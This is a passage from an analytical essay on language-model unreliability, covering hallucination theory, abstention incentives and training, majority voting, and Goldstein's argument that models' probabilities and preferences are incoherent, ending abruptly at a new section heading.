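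## The view that unreliability is an engineering problem

On the engineering view, the large differences between models come from their data, their training and the way developers score them. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, give its fullest defence. They argue that pretraining produces false statements for ordinary statistical reasons, and that later training fails to remove them because the usual tests reward guessing.

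### Why pretraining produces false statements

The argument starts from the idea that producing true statements is harder than recognising them. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the source of the training text and half of them errors drawn at random from all plausible errors. The task is to label each statement "valid" or "error". Any language model can serve as a crude labeller if a program marks as valid every statement to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

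*g* ≥ 2*m* − |V|/|E| − δ

- *g* is the chance that the model produces an error when it generates a statement.
- *m* is the share of the pile that the labeller gets wrong.
- |V| is the number of valid statements.
- δ is a measure of poor calibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements marked valid and the total probability that the training source gives to the same statements.

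The factor of two comes from the way the pile is built. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the pile, but if the labeller marks it valid, the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice that share. If the labeller rejects a true statement, the model has given that statement too little probability. When δ is small, most of the missing probability has to go to errors.

For example, a question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". |V|/|E| is therefore about 0.005. If the labeller mislabels 20% of the pile and δ is 0.01, the model must give a wrong date at least 38% of the time.

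A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem because its δ is very large. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because a simple rescaling of probabilities would help a model with a large δ predict its training text better. The theorem therefore implies that base models make errors, but later training can escape this result by increasing δ. Kalai and colleagues say that a finished model should be poorly calibrated in this sense, because it should not hallucinate.

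### Facts that appear once

The labeller does worst on facts that follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues use the number of these facts that appear exactly once in the training data to estimate how many a model will get wrong, an idea they trace to Alan Turing. If 1,000 mentions of birthdays include 200 people who appear only once, the chance that the next mention is of someone new is about 20%. The model can only guess that person's birthday or abstain.

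For facts of this kind, they prove that with a probability of at least 99%

*g* ≥ *s* − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *N* is the number of training examples, *s* is the share of them whose fact appears exactly once, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With a billion examples, an *s* of 20% and perfect calibration, a base model gets at least 19% of birthdays wrong. With only 10,000 examples, the third term is about 0.9, so the formula gives no useful lower limit. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can have an error rate close to *s*, so with enough data the limit is nearly exact.

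The formula predicts few errors about capital cities, which appear many times in the training data. It doesn't explain why models invent book and article references, since publications usually appear in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model may be a poor way to store references, and note that a database of titles would be more reliable.

They illustrate this second cause of error with trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model uses only "out of" to predict the next word. It can't reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind", so it is wrong at least half the time. This error is structural for trigram models, but engineers can remove it by building a model that uses the whole sentence.

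### Why later training leaves the guesses in place

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for "I don't know". WildBench's scoring guide may still rate an abstention below an answer with factual errors. If developers choose between models by such scores, they will favor a model that guesses over an otherwise identical one that abstains.

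The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −*L*, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average.

| Chance that the guess is right | Average score with no penalty | Average score with a penalty of 1 | Average score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | −0.8 | −2.6 |
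| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Guessing beats abstaining when *p* is above *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3. The tax firm made the same kind of choice. If an accountant costs $100 and the fine is $1,000, the firm should file immediately when the return is more than 90% likely to be right, which is the threshold for a penalty of 9.

No single penalty suits every use, so Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", in which each question states how the test will score the answer. They reran SimpleQA with two models to show the effect. Without a stated rubric, GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of the questions and got 16.0% right, while o4-mini got 20.6% right. When the prompt said to make a best guess because only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini abstained on 1.5% and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini's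 wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7% of the questions.

This shows that instructions can greatly change how often a model guesses, but it doesn't show that a model can guess at the right times. Kalai and colleagues also tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with stated penalties of 3 and 9. All four scored below zero, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

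### Changing the incentives

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduced GPT-5 mini's wrong answers by changing only the prompt. With a plain prompt, the model answered 97% of the questions in PopQA, a test that includes many obscure facts, and 53% of its answers were wrong. The new prompt asked for a confidence figure, stated five principles such as telling the truth, and said the model would score +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining. The model then answered 56% of the questions, and 36% of its answers were wrong. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from about 52% to 20%.

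Zong and colleagues tested whether the model was abstaining on the right questions by making it guess after each abstention. It had originally answered 81% of the questions it could get right and abstained on 64% of those it got wrong, which is much better than abstaining at random. But a simpler method did slightly better for this model. A program kept only the answers with the highest stated confidence, again about 56% of them, and 32% of those were wrong.

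The model also adjusted poorly to the size of the penalty. An agent that maximises expected value should answer only if it is more than 70% likely to be right under the original payoffs, and more than 99.4% likely with a penalty of 100. Without the five principles in the prompt, 41.8% of the answers were wrong at a penalty of 1 and 42.5% at a penalty of 100. The model clearly wasn't calculating expected value correctly, which supports the missing-framework view on this point. However, a larger reward for abstaining had a strong effect.

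Training can change a model's behaviour more thoroughly than a prompt. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained small models with two reward schemes. The first gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The second was the same except that it gave 0 for an abstention. Their training method compares several responses to the same question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If one response is wrong and the other is "I don't know", the first scheme gives both −1, so the model learns nothing from the comparison. The second scheme gives them −1 and 0, so the model learns to prefer abstaining.

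The table shows the average results of Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on four tests when a search program supplied it with relevant documents.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Abstention scores −1 | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Abstention scores 0 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Giving abstentions a neutral score cut wrong answers by more than half compared with the other scheme, but it also lowered accuracy by about eight points. The model still got more answers right than before training. This is the best evidence here that incentives cause a large share of errors, because the comparison changed the reward and kept the model the same. But about 30% of the answers it gave were still wrong, and just over half were wrong on MuSiQue, a test that requires combining several facts.

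### When training for abstention goes too far

A penalty for errors can also make a model stop answering. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) analyse a model that answers with probability *a* and otherwise abstains. Each training step changes the score that determines *a* by an amount proportional to *a*(1 − *a*). That product is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. A model that has almost stopped answering therefore learns very slowly to start again.

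Developers usually add a term to the training objective that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. Che and colleagues prove that the most common version of this term contains the same factor, so it also becomes too weak to help. The collapse happens only if answering every question would lose points on average and the same few parameters control whether the model answers easy and hard questions. Training on the hard questions then pushes the model towards abstaining on the easy ones as well.

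A developer could easily miss the problem, because the average reward rises from a negative number towards zero as the model stops answering. Within ten training steps of one experiment, a model of 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions that it could still solve. *KARL* (2026) describes a related problem, in which the model learns to abstain before it has found the right answers because many groups of responses early in training contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Once every response in a group is an abstention, the model has no difference between responses to learn from.

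Wei and colleagues' models kept answering, so collapse is not inevitable. Che and colleagues also propose a repair. The model always answers during training and, as in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, its reward depends partly on its stated confidence, *c*. That part of the reward is 1 − (1 − *c*)² if the answer is right and 1 − *c*² if it is wrong. If the answer has a 70% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.79 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.70 for reporting 1, so the model does better by stating its confidence accurately than by overstating it. A separate rule withholds low-confidence answers once the model is in use. In their experiments, the repair increased the number of questions answered and improved both accuracy and calibration. It also moves the final decision on whether to answer from the model to an explicit rule, as the missing-framework view would recommend.

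### Whether a model can detect what it does not know

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology*, reject the incentive argument. In their view, a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, stores statistical relations between tokens and has no access to the world, so nothing inside it corresponds to not knowing something. It produces "I don't know" as it would any other sequence of tokens, when the context resembles earlier examples of abstention. They argue that better incentives may reduce hallucinations, but only an outside check can eliminate them.

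Evidence for this view comes from the Licensing Oracle, a program that checks a model's answers against a structured database and makes the model abstain when it can't confirm them. In tests with questions about philosophers and US rivers, the program let no false answers through, while prompting and further training did not eliminate them.

This shows well what an outside check can do when a reliable database covers the subject. It doesn't show that a model cannot detect its own ignorance, because a program that approves only what a correct database confirms will let no false answers through, whatever happens inside the model.

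In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before each model produced its first token, they took the highest score of any token that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest score of any token that would begin an abstention. When they compared an answerable question with an unanswerable one, the difference was larger for the answerable question about 81% of the time on average. So the models did contain information about whether a question had an answer, contrary to Ackermann and Emanuilov's claim.

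The models often failed to use this information, and on average they favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to answer or abstain to a small share of the components, typically about 5%. Components in the earlier layers pushed towards answering, and later ones pushed towards abstaining but were often too weak to reverse the decision. A small program trained to read these components made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the model did.

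That looks like an engineering problem, since the information was there and a modest addition made better use of it. However, many of the test questions had no known answer or lacked a necessary document. A question about something like Kalai's birthday has an answer that the model doesn't know, and that gap may be harder to detect.

### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

Engineers often get reliable behaviour from parts that fail. In 1952 the mathematician John von Neumann gave lectures on how to build a reliable machine from unreliable components. His basic method was to run several copies of a component and use the majority output. By the same reasoning, no single language model has to be reliable as long as the whole system is.

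Suppose three checkers judge a tax return and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong with probability 0.1³ = 0.001, and exactly two are wrong with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027. The majority is therefore wrong 2.8% of the time.

Now suppose that half of each checker's errors come from a shared cause, such as a sentence in a tax guide that misleads all three. All three are then wrong in the same 5% of cases. For each checker's total error rate to be 10%, it must also be wrong independently in about 5.3% of the remaining cases.

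| Number of checkers | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, half of the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| Very many | almost 0% | 5% |

No number of checkers brings the last column below 5%, because they all make the shared errors together.

Voting is most valuable in long tasks, where a small error rate at each step can ruin the result. If a model gets each step wrong 1% of the time, it has about one chance in 23,000 of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake. With three independent votes at each step the chance of success is 74%, and with five it is 99%. A task of a million steps needs only nine votes per step to reach almost 99%, so the number of votes needed per step grows slowly as the task gets longer. But if a shared failure affects one step in a thousand, adding votes cannot raise the chance of completing 1,000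 steps above 37%.

This arithmetic also holds only if someone can divide the task into small steps whose answers a program can compare. That is easy for a long addition but much harder for a question such as whether a client's new business will survive.

### How often errors repeat

Kalai and colleagues provide a way to estimate how many errors a model shares with itself. They asked each of the four frontier models every SimpleQA question twice, and the same model then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the system gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The scores that Kalai and colleagues report imply these rates, to within about a point:

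| Model | Right, single answer | Wrong, single answer | Right, after the consistency check | Wrong, after the consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from the first three models and one-third of those from Claude Opus 4.5, a large gain for a simple method. If the errors had been independent, the check would have removed almost all of them, because two independent wrong answers to a question about a name or a date would rarely match. The wrong answers that remained were therefore mostly mistakes the model made twice, unless the judge wrongly treated different answers as consistent. Asking the same model more times will not remove a mistake it makes every time.

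Checkers built on different models may share fewer errors, but developers train many models on much of the same internet text, so a popular misconception could cause the same error in all the checkers.

Training also affects how well voting, one of the main engineering remedies, works. Wei and colleagues sampled many answers from Llama 3.1 8B and took the most common one. Before further training, more samples steadily reduced wrong answers and increased both right answers and abstentions. After training that rewarded only accuracy, and therefore rewarded guessing, the model almost never abstained and voting helped much less. With many samples, it could even give more wrong answers than the model without that training.

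### The record in 2025 and 2026

The best recent figures on hallucination come from AA-Omniscience, a test of difficult questions on subjects including law, health and software engineering. It adds a point for a right answer, gives nothing for an abstention and subtracts a point for a wrong answer, which is the penalty of 1 in the earlier table. Overall scores range from −100 to 100.

When the company Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0. According to Artificial Analysis, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 33 by late April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 44 in September. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon then scored 54, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). That last score comes from a revised version of the test, which may explain part of the rise. Claude Fable 5.1,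 for example, scored 43 in Artificial Analysis's September standings and 46 in the later ones.

The test also has a hallucination rate, which is a model's wrong answers as a share of its wrong answers and abstentions combined. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, a news article (Voss, 2026), gives the rate for Gemini 4 Carbon. Hallucination rates and scores together give an estimate of how often three of the models answered wrongly and how often they abstained.

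| Model and date of standings | Right | Wrong | Abstained or answered only in part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026 | about 56% | about 2% | about 42% | 54 |

If Voss's 4.2% refers to all questions instead, Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 58% of them correctly and about 4% incorrectly. Either way, it gave about as many correct answers as GPT-5.5 and far fewer wrong ones. This strongly supports the engineering view, although the comparison is inexact because the test was revised, and the 4.2% comes from a single news article. Other models may do even better on this measure, since Artificial Analysis lists another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, as having the lowest rate.

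Tom's Hardware takes the score of 54 as a sign that the best models are still far from consistently reliable at recalling information. The score alone does not show this, because a model that answered 54% of the questions correctly and abstained on the rest would also score 54. Such a model would know too little for some uses, but all the answers it gave would be correct.

A low hallucination rate can also mislead, because a model can achieve it by declining to answer almost every question. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

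Better test results have not yet stopped errors from causing harm in practice. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving citations invented by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. Wider use of AI and more thorough searching could explain much of the increase, so it does not show that models are getting worse. Many of the filings may also have come from older models. But false citations are easy to check, and the people who submitted these had checked them poorly or not at all.

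## Whether language models are bound to be incoherent

Better training can change how often a model answers and how often it is right, but it doesn't ensure that its answers are consistent with each other. An agent is coherent if its stated probabilities obey the axioms of probability and its choices follow a consistent ranking. Language models have no explicit decision framework with coherence built in, though training might still teach them to behave coherently. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that no amount of training can teach them this. A model picks a reply because it is a likely continuation of the text, while a rational agent picks an action for its expected value, and he argues that likelihood cannot substitute for value.

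### Best guesses that do not fit together

Suppose a model checks the 20 lines of a tax return one at a time and assigns each line a 95% chance of being right. If mistakes in different lines are independent, the chance that the whole return is right is 0.95^20, or about 36%. A model that always gives the more likely answer will mark every line right and the whole return wrong. These verdicts contradict each other, but an accountant with the same estimates who had to answer "right" or "wrong" each time would give the same ones.

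Goldstein begins with a smaller example of this kind. He grants that some philosophers see nothing irrational in it, because they think an assertion only has to be a best guess. So he turns to stated probabilities, and then to bets.

In his main example, statements A and B cannot both be true, and the model divides its probability among three hypotheses about how likely each statement is.

| Hypothesis | Model's probability for it | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of "A or B" |
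|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Model's likeliest answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |

Each hypothesis is coherent, since its chances for A and B add up to its chance for "A or B". But the model receives the three questions separately and gives its most likely answer to each. For A and for B, that answer comes from hypothesis 1. For "A or B", hypotheses 2 and 3 both give 30%, so that answer has a probability of 0.6 and is more likely than 70%.

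Goldstein imagines a casino in which each bet pays $100 if a statement is true, and the model names the price at which it is equally willing to buy or sell the bet. The casino sells the model a bet on A for $30 and a bet on B for $40, and buys a bet on "A or B" from it for $30. Anyone who bets at these prices will lose money whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

| What happens | Balance after the trades | Model wins | Model pays out | Final result |
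|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is true | −$40 | $100 | $100 | −$40 |
| B is true | −$40 | $100 | $100 | −$40 |
| Neither is true | −$40 | $0 | $0 | −$40 |

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using this kind of loss to test models. He relies on Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a set of probabilities is coherent if and only if no Dutch book exists against it. His measure is the largest sure loss per dollar staked. In Goldstein's example, the model loses $40 on three $100 bets, or about 13 cents per dollar. This figure also measures how far the answers are from coherence. Making them add up requires moving at least one of them by at least 13.3 percentage points, for example by changing all three to 16.7%, 26.7% and 43.3%. A program can calculate this measure without knowing whether A or B is true.

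### Preferences that run in a circle

Goldstein constructs a similar example for choices. The model divides its probability among four rankings of three actions.

| Ranking, best action first | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 |

Rankings that put A above B have a total probability of 0.6. The total is also 0.6 for those that put B above C, and for those that put C above A. A model that gives its most likely answer therefore chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A.

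This makes the model a money pump. If it starts with C, a trader can charge it a small fee to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. The model then has C again but has paid three fees, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

The arithmetic is the same as in the Marquis de Condorcet's eighteenth-century voting paradox, in which every voter has a consistent ranking but the majority's preferences form a circle. In Goldstein's example, the rankings correspond to the voters and their probabilities to the votes.

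### What the proof assumes

The argument depends on four assumptions:

- The model is semantically coherent, which means that its token probabilities depend on what a question means. For example, "yes" is as likely after "Is A true?" as "no" is after "Is A false?"
- The system picks its replies by token probability, with either a greedy or a sampling decoder.
- Each question comes in a separate prompt.
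- No hypothesis or ranking has a probability above 0.5. If one did, its answer would always be the likeliest, and a greedy decoder would give coherent answers. A sampling decoder could still contradict itself, because it sometimes draws a less likely answer.

Real models do not fully meet the condition of semantic coherence. Goldstein cites the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space cannot answer "Who was the first woman in space?" Such failures could make the model coherent only if they happened to cancel out the conflicts between its answers. Goldstein expects that a model that answered some questions first and then made its other answers fit would be worse at predicting text, because people who accept A usually accept "A or B" as well.

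The fourth assumption is weaker than it looks, because a model can spread its probability widely without its pairwise comparisons forming a cycle. Suppose it gives 0.4 to the ranking A, B, C, 0.3 to A, C, B and 0.3 to B, A, C. No ranking has more than half of the probability, yet A ranks above B with probability 0.7, B ranks above C with probability 0.7, and A always ranks above C.

Goldstein claims that a cycle must appear somewhere once the model spreads its probability over enough rankings. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) fits language models with a standard statistical model of choice that is a counterexample. It gives each option an average value and adds independent random noise from a bell curve. Every possible ranking then has some probability, but in any pair, the option with the higher average always wins more than half of the time. A greedy decoder would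 choose the option with the higher average each time, so it would never produce a cycle, even with hundreds of options. A cycle requires rankings that conflict in a circular way, and Goldstein himself says how often choices are incoherent will depend on how far the rankings agree.

Goldstein's case for incoherent probabilities is harder to rebut. The example above works only because hypotheses 2 and 3 assign the same probability to "A or B". If hypothesis 3 gave B a 15% chance, it would give "A or B" 35%, and the model would answer 30%, 40% and 70%, where the first two add up to the third. But Goldstein shows that another question would still expose a conflict. If asked whether the chance of "A or B" is either 30% or 35%, the model would answer "yes" with a probability of 0.6.

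### Single conversations and internal states

Goldstein accepts that a model can be coherent within one conversation, because it can take its earlier answers into account. If the first question is about A, the model answers 30%, which only hypothesis 1 supports, and can then answer 40% for B and 70% for "A or B". If the first question is about "A or B", it answers 30%, which rules out hypothesis 1. Each conversation is coherent, but the model's probability for "A or B" differs by 40 percentage points between them.

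Goldstein concludes that any coherent agent exists only within a single conversation. If a firm checks each return in a new conversation, the model may therefore apply different standards to different returns. The firm can still get consistent answers about a single return by putting all its questions in one prompt.

Another objection is that a model may hold coherent probabilities internally, even if its answers conflict. Researchers have tried to extract such probabilities from the scores the model assigns to "yes" and "no", or from the activity of the network's components. Goldstein replies that these internal states are not beliefs, because a belief combines with desires to select an action, while a language model's output depends only on which text is likely. He also imagines a person trapped inside a model who controls only its token probabilities, and argues that the outputs would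 still lose money in the casino, however rational that person was.

This reply matters less for checking a model's output than for deciding whether the model has a mind, because a program can read an internal state and act on it whether or not that state is a belief. Nguyen and co-authors trained a small program to read a few components, and it made better decisions about when to abstain than the models did.

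### Averaging the answers

A simple program can remove the incoherence in Goldstein's main example. It asks each question many times, lets the model sample its answers, and averages them:

- A: 0.4 × 30% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% = 21%
- B: 0.4 × 40% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.3 × 10% = 25%
- "A or B": 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 30% = 46%

The averaged probabilities add up because a weighted average of coherent hypotheses is coherent, provided the weights stay the same. With 1,000 samples per question, random variation would typically leave a gap of about 0.8 percentage points. A program that can read the token probabilities can calculate the averages exactly.

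The program has to use the mean. Majority voting takes the most common answer, which gives the original 30%, 40% and 30%, so it would leave this incoherence in place. Taking the median gives 20%, 20% and 30%.

Averaging also removes the cycle of preferences. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 40% of those with C, so it averages 50%, as do B and C. A program that pays only for an option with a higher average would refuse all three trades.

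Goldstein gives the figures 21%, 25% and 46% as the opinions of a rational person who is unsure which hypothesis is right. He considers whether a network could average over the hypotheses internally and then state the result with certainty. He thinks training discourages this, because it penalises extreme token probabilities and rewards a model for matching the variety of answers in its training text. He does not consider a program that averages a model's sampled answers.

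Such a program is outside his proof because it no longer picks its reply by token probability. Goldstein could say that the whole system, not the model, is then the coherent agent. That would save his thesis about models, but a firm that needs coherent probabilities can still use the whole system.

Averaging has a more practical weakness: it relies on semantic coherence. Suppose the wording of the question about "A or B" led the model to give hypothesis 1 a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.4. The average for that question would be 54%, while the averages for A and B would still add up to 46%, and taking more samples would not close the gap.

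### What reinforcement learning might change

In a note, Goldstein treats reinforcement learning as irrelevant because a model trained with it still produces token probabilities. That is true, but reinforcement learning changes those probabilities and could raise the probability of one answer above 0.5.

It could even favour the coherent answers. Suppose developers scored a model's forecasts with the reward that Che and co-authors use for stated confidence. If events like A happen 21% of the time, the best policy is to answer "21%" every time. A model that followed the best policy for all three questions would always answer 21%, 25% and 46%.

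However, the incentive is weak. For the question about A, always answering 21% scores only 0.0069 more on average than sampling among 30%, 10% and 20%. Training could easily stop before removing the variation, and we would need experiments to find out whether it does.

Andrews reports that Chandak and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model on the outcomes of real events, and that its forecasts became more consistent with one another although the reward did not depend on consistency. This is some indirect evidence that training for accuracy can improve coherence, but it doesn't show whether any answer's probability rose above 0.5.

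### How coherent are models' preferences?

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models, the newest from 2024, on 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. Each prompt described two outcomes and asked the model to pick one by replying "A" or "B". The researchers usually sampled ten answers per prompt and presented each pair in both orders. They then drew random groups of three outcomes and estimated how often the choices formed a cycle.

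The largest models produced cycles less than 1% of the time, compared with 25% for a model choosing at random. This result also limits how common cycles like Goldstein's can be. If a model's most likely choices among three outcomes form a cycle, independently sampled choices will form one at least 25% of the time. Since the average was below 1%, fewer than 4% of the groups can have such a cycle.

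These figures describe preferences after averaging over both orders of the options. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often picked whichever option was labelled "A", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt does not allow a tie. They found that averaging made the choices fit a consistent ranking much better, but a user who asks only once gets an answer that may depend on the labels.

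Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, designed a harder test and ran it on newer models. They took outcomes from the earlier study and wrote a set of seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. To give an invented example, a set might range from a treatment that eases one symptom to one that cures a disease. After checking the order of the versions with people and another model, they kept 100 sets. Each model then compared every version with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair.

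If a model prefers the partial treatment to a new park, it should also prefer the cure to the park. So as the versions improve, the share of comparisons they win against a given statement should never fall. The researchers checked this condition on 3,000 sequences for each model. Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of sequences met it, with a range from 10.1% to 80.1%. The table gives the results for models tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

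| Model | Consistent sequences without reasoning | Consistent sequences with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped five of the six models. Larger models had no clear advantage, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4 in both conditions. This conflicts with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models are more coherent, though the small models may have learned partly from the outputs of large ones.

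When Ajayi and colleagues asked the models to compare two versions of the same outcome directly, the models chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. So a model that chooses the partial treatment over the park, and the park over the cure, usually also chooses the cure over the partial treatment, which creates a cycle that a trader could exploit.

The test is strict, because one small dip in seven results makes a whole sequence fail. If dips were independent, an average of 59.5% would mean that about 92% of individual steps went the right way. The test is also too lenient in one respect, because a model passes if its results never change. A model that always chose the treatment over the park, however weak the treatment, would score 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score but the smallest share of sequences with a clear upward trend (58%), so its lead may come partly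 from preferences that barely respond to the improvements.

Goldstein's account fits one pattern in these results. With reasoning switched on, 89% of the sequences about life and species were consistent, compared with 43% for religion and 39% for personal freedom. People disagree most about the last two, so the training text probably supports several conflicting rankings. But the experiment doesn't show how the models divided their probability. All trials used a temperature of 0, so a model would choose the same option whether it gave that option 51% or 99%.

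Language models do better on simpler tests. Andrews reports that when Chen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to divide budgets between two goods, its average consistency was above 0.997 on a scale where 1 is perfect, higher than that of people in comparable experiments. He points out that choices among many goods would be a harder test.

### How coherent are models' beliefs?

Researchers can use forecasting to test stated probabilities in the way Goldstein describes. Andrews reports that Paleka and colleagues (2025) asked models for forecasts of logically related events, such as an event and its opposite, or two events separately and together. They measured inconsistency by how much an adversary could improve the forecasts regardless of the outcome. Even models that used extended reasoning gave substantially inconsistent forecasts.

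Other researchers ask whether a model updates its probabilities as Bayes' rule requires. Suppose a model is given the results of some coin tosses and assigns heads a 60% chance on the next toss. If it then predicts a toss and updates as though the prediction were a real result, its probability for heads may rise or fall, but it should average 60%. Otherwise the change is predictable, and the first estimate should already have included it. Mathematicians call a quantity with no expected change a martingale.

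*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of this kind that Falck and colleagues (2024) ran with artificial data such as random numbers. The models learned in context, meaning they picked up the pattern from examples in the prompt without any change to their parameters. The models violated the martingale condition, and Falck and colleagues concluded that language models are not Bayesian in general.

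Kim and colleagues applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They asked two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, to answer the same question many times in a row, adding each answer to the prompt, and read the probability of every option from the token scores. In an example with Llama, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The drift shrank when the prompt began with five answers that the model had given independently, and shrank further when they trained the model to make its early probabilities match its later ones.

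These methods made the model more coherent, but their effect on calibration varied. The table shows Llama's results on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers | 50.0% | 12.7 points |
| Repeated answers after five independent ones | 78.0% | 19.7 points |
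| Extra training and five independent answers | 77.0% | 6.7 points |
| One direct question | 78.0% | 10.7 points |

Adding five independent answers reduced the drift but made calibration worse. Adding the training as well gave the best calibration. Kim and colleagues conclude that a model with stable probabilities can still be badly calibrated, since Bayesian reasoning requires the martingale condition, but meeting it does not guarantee that the probabilities match the facts.

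Training can also target Bayes' rule directly. Andrews reports that in a study by Qiu and colleagues (2026), language models applied the rule incorrectly but improved dramatically after training on a Bayesian program's predictions, and that the improvement carried over to new tasks. This counts against the claim that later training cannot give a model the functions of a decision framework. But behaving more like a Bayesian program on some tasks does not give the model explicit hypotheses that someone could inspect.

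### Whether incoherence predicts mistakes in checking

According to Andrews, Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent forecasters were also more accurate. But forecasting is a different task from checking, and none of these experiments measured whether a model that gives incoherent answers is worse at judging other people's work.

If two of a model's answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but consistent answers can all be wrong. The tax firm's model that marks every return "correct" could give each one a 100% chance of being right and a 0% chance of containing a mistake. Those probabilities are coherent, but the model is useless as a checker. The model that catches 98 of every 100 faulty returns could give probabilities that don't sum to 100% and still be valuable.

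Contradictions can still serve as a warning. Kalai and co-authors removed many wrong answers to factual questions by discarding those that changed on a second attempt, and a firm could check tax returns the same way. Suppose a model puts the chance that a return is right at 94% and, in a separate prompt, the chance that it contains a mistake at 14%. The second answer implies only an 86% chance that the return is right. The firm's threshold for filing without help is 90%, so the two answers lead to different decisions. The firm can send such returns to the accountant.

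This would not catch mistakes that the model makes under both wordings. To find out how many it does catch, the accountant could rework one random sample of returns with conflicting answers and another with consistent answers, then compare how often the model approved a faulty return in each.

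## Whether a formal decision framework would make a system reliable

A system that used explicit hypotheses, Bayes' rule and expected values would be coherent, but it could still be wrong about the world. Whether it learns the truth depends largely on the hypotheses it starts with. Such a framework therefore might not give a system the reliability that language models lack, contrary to the missing-framework view.

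### What Bayes' rule guarantees

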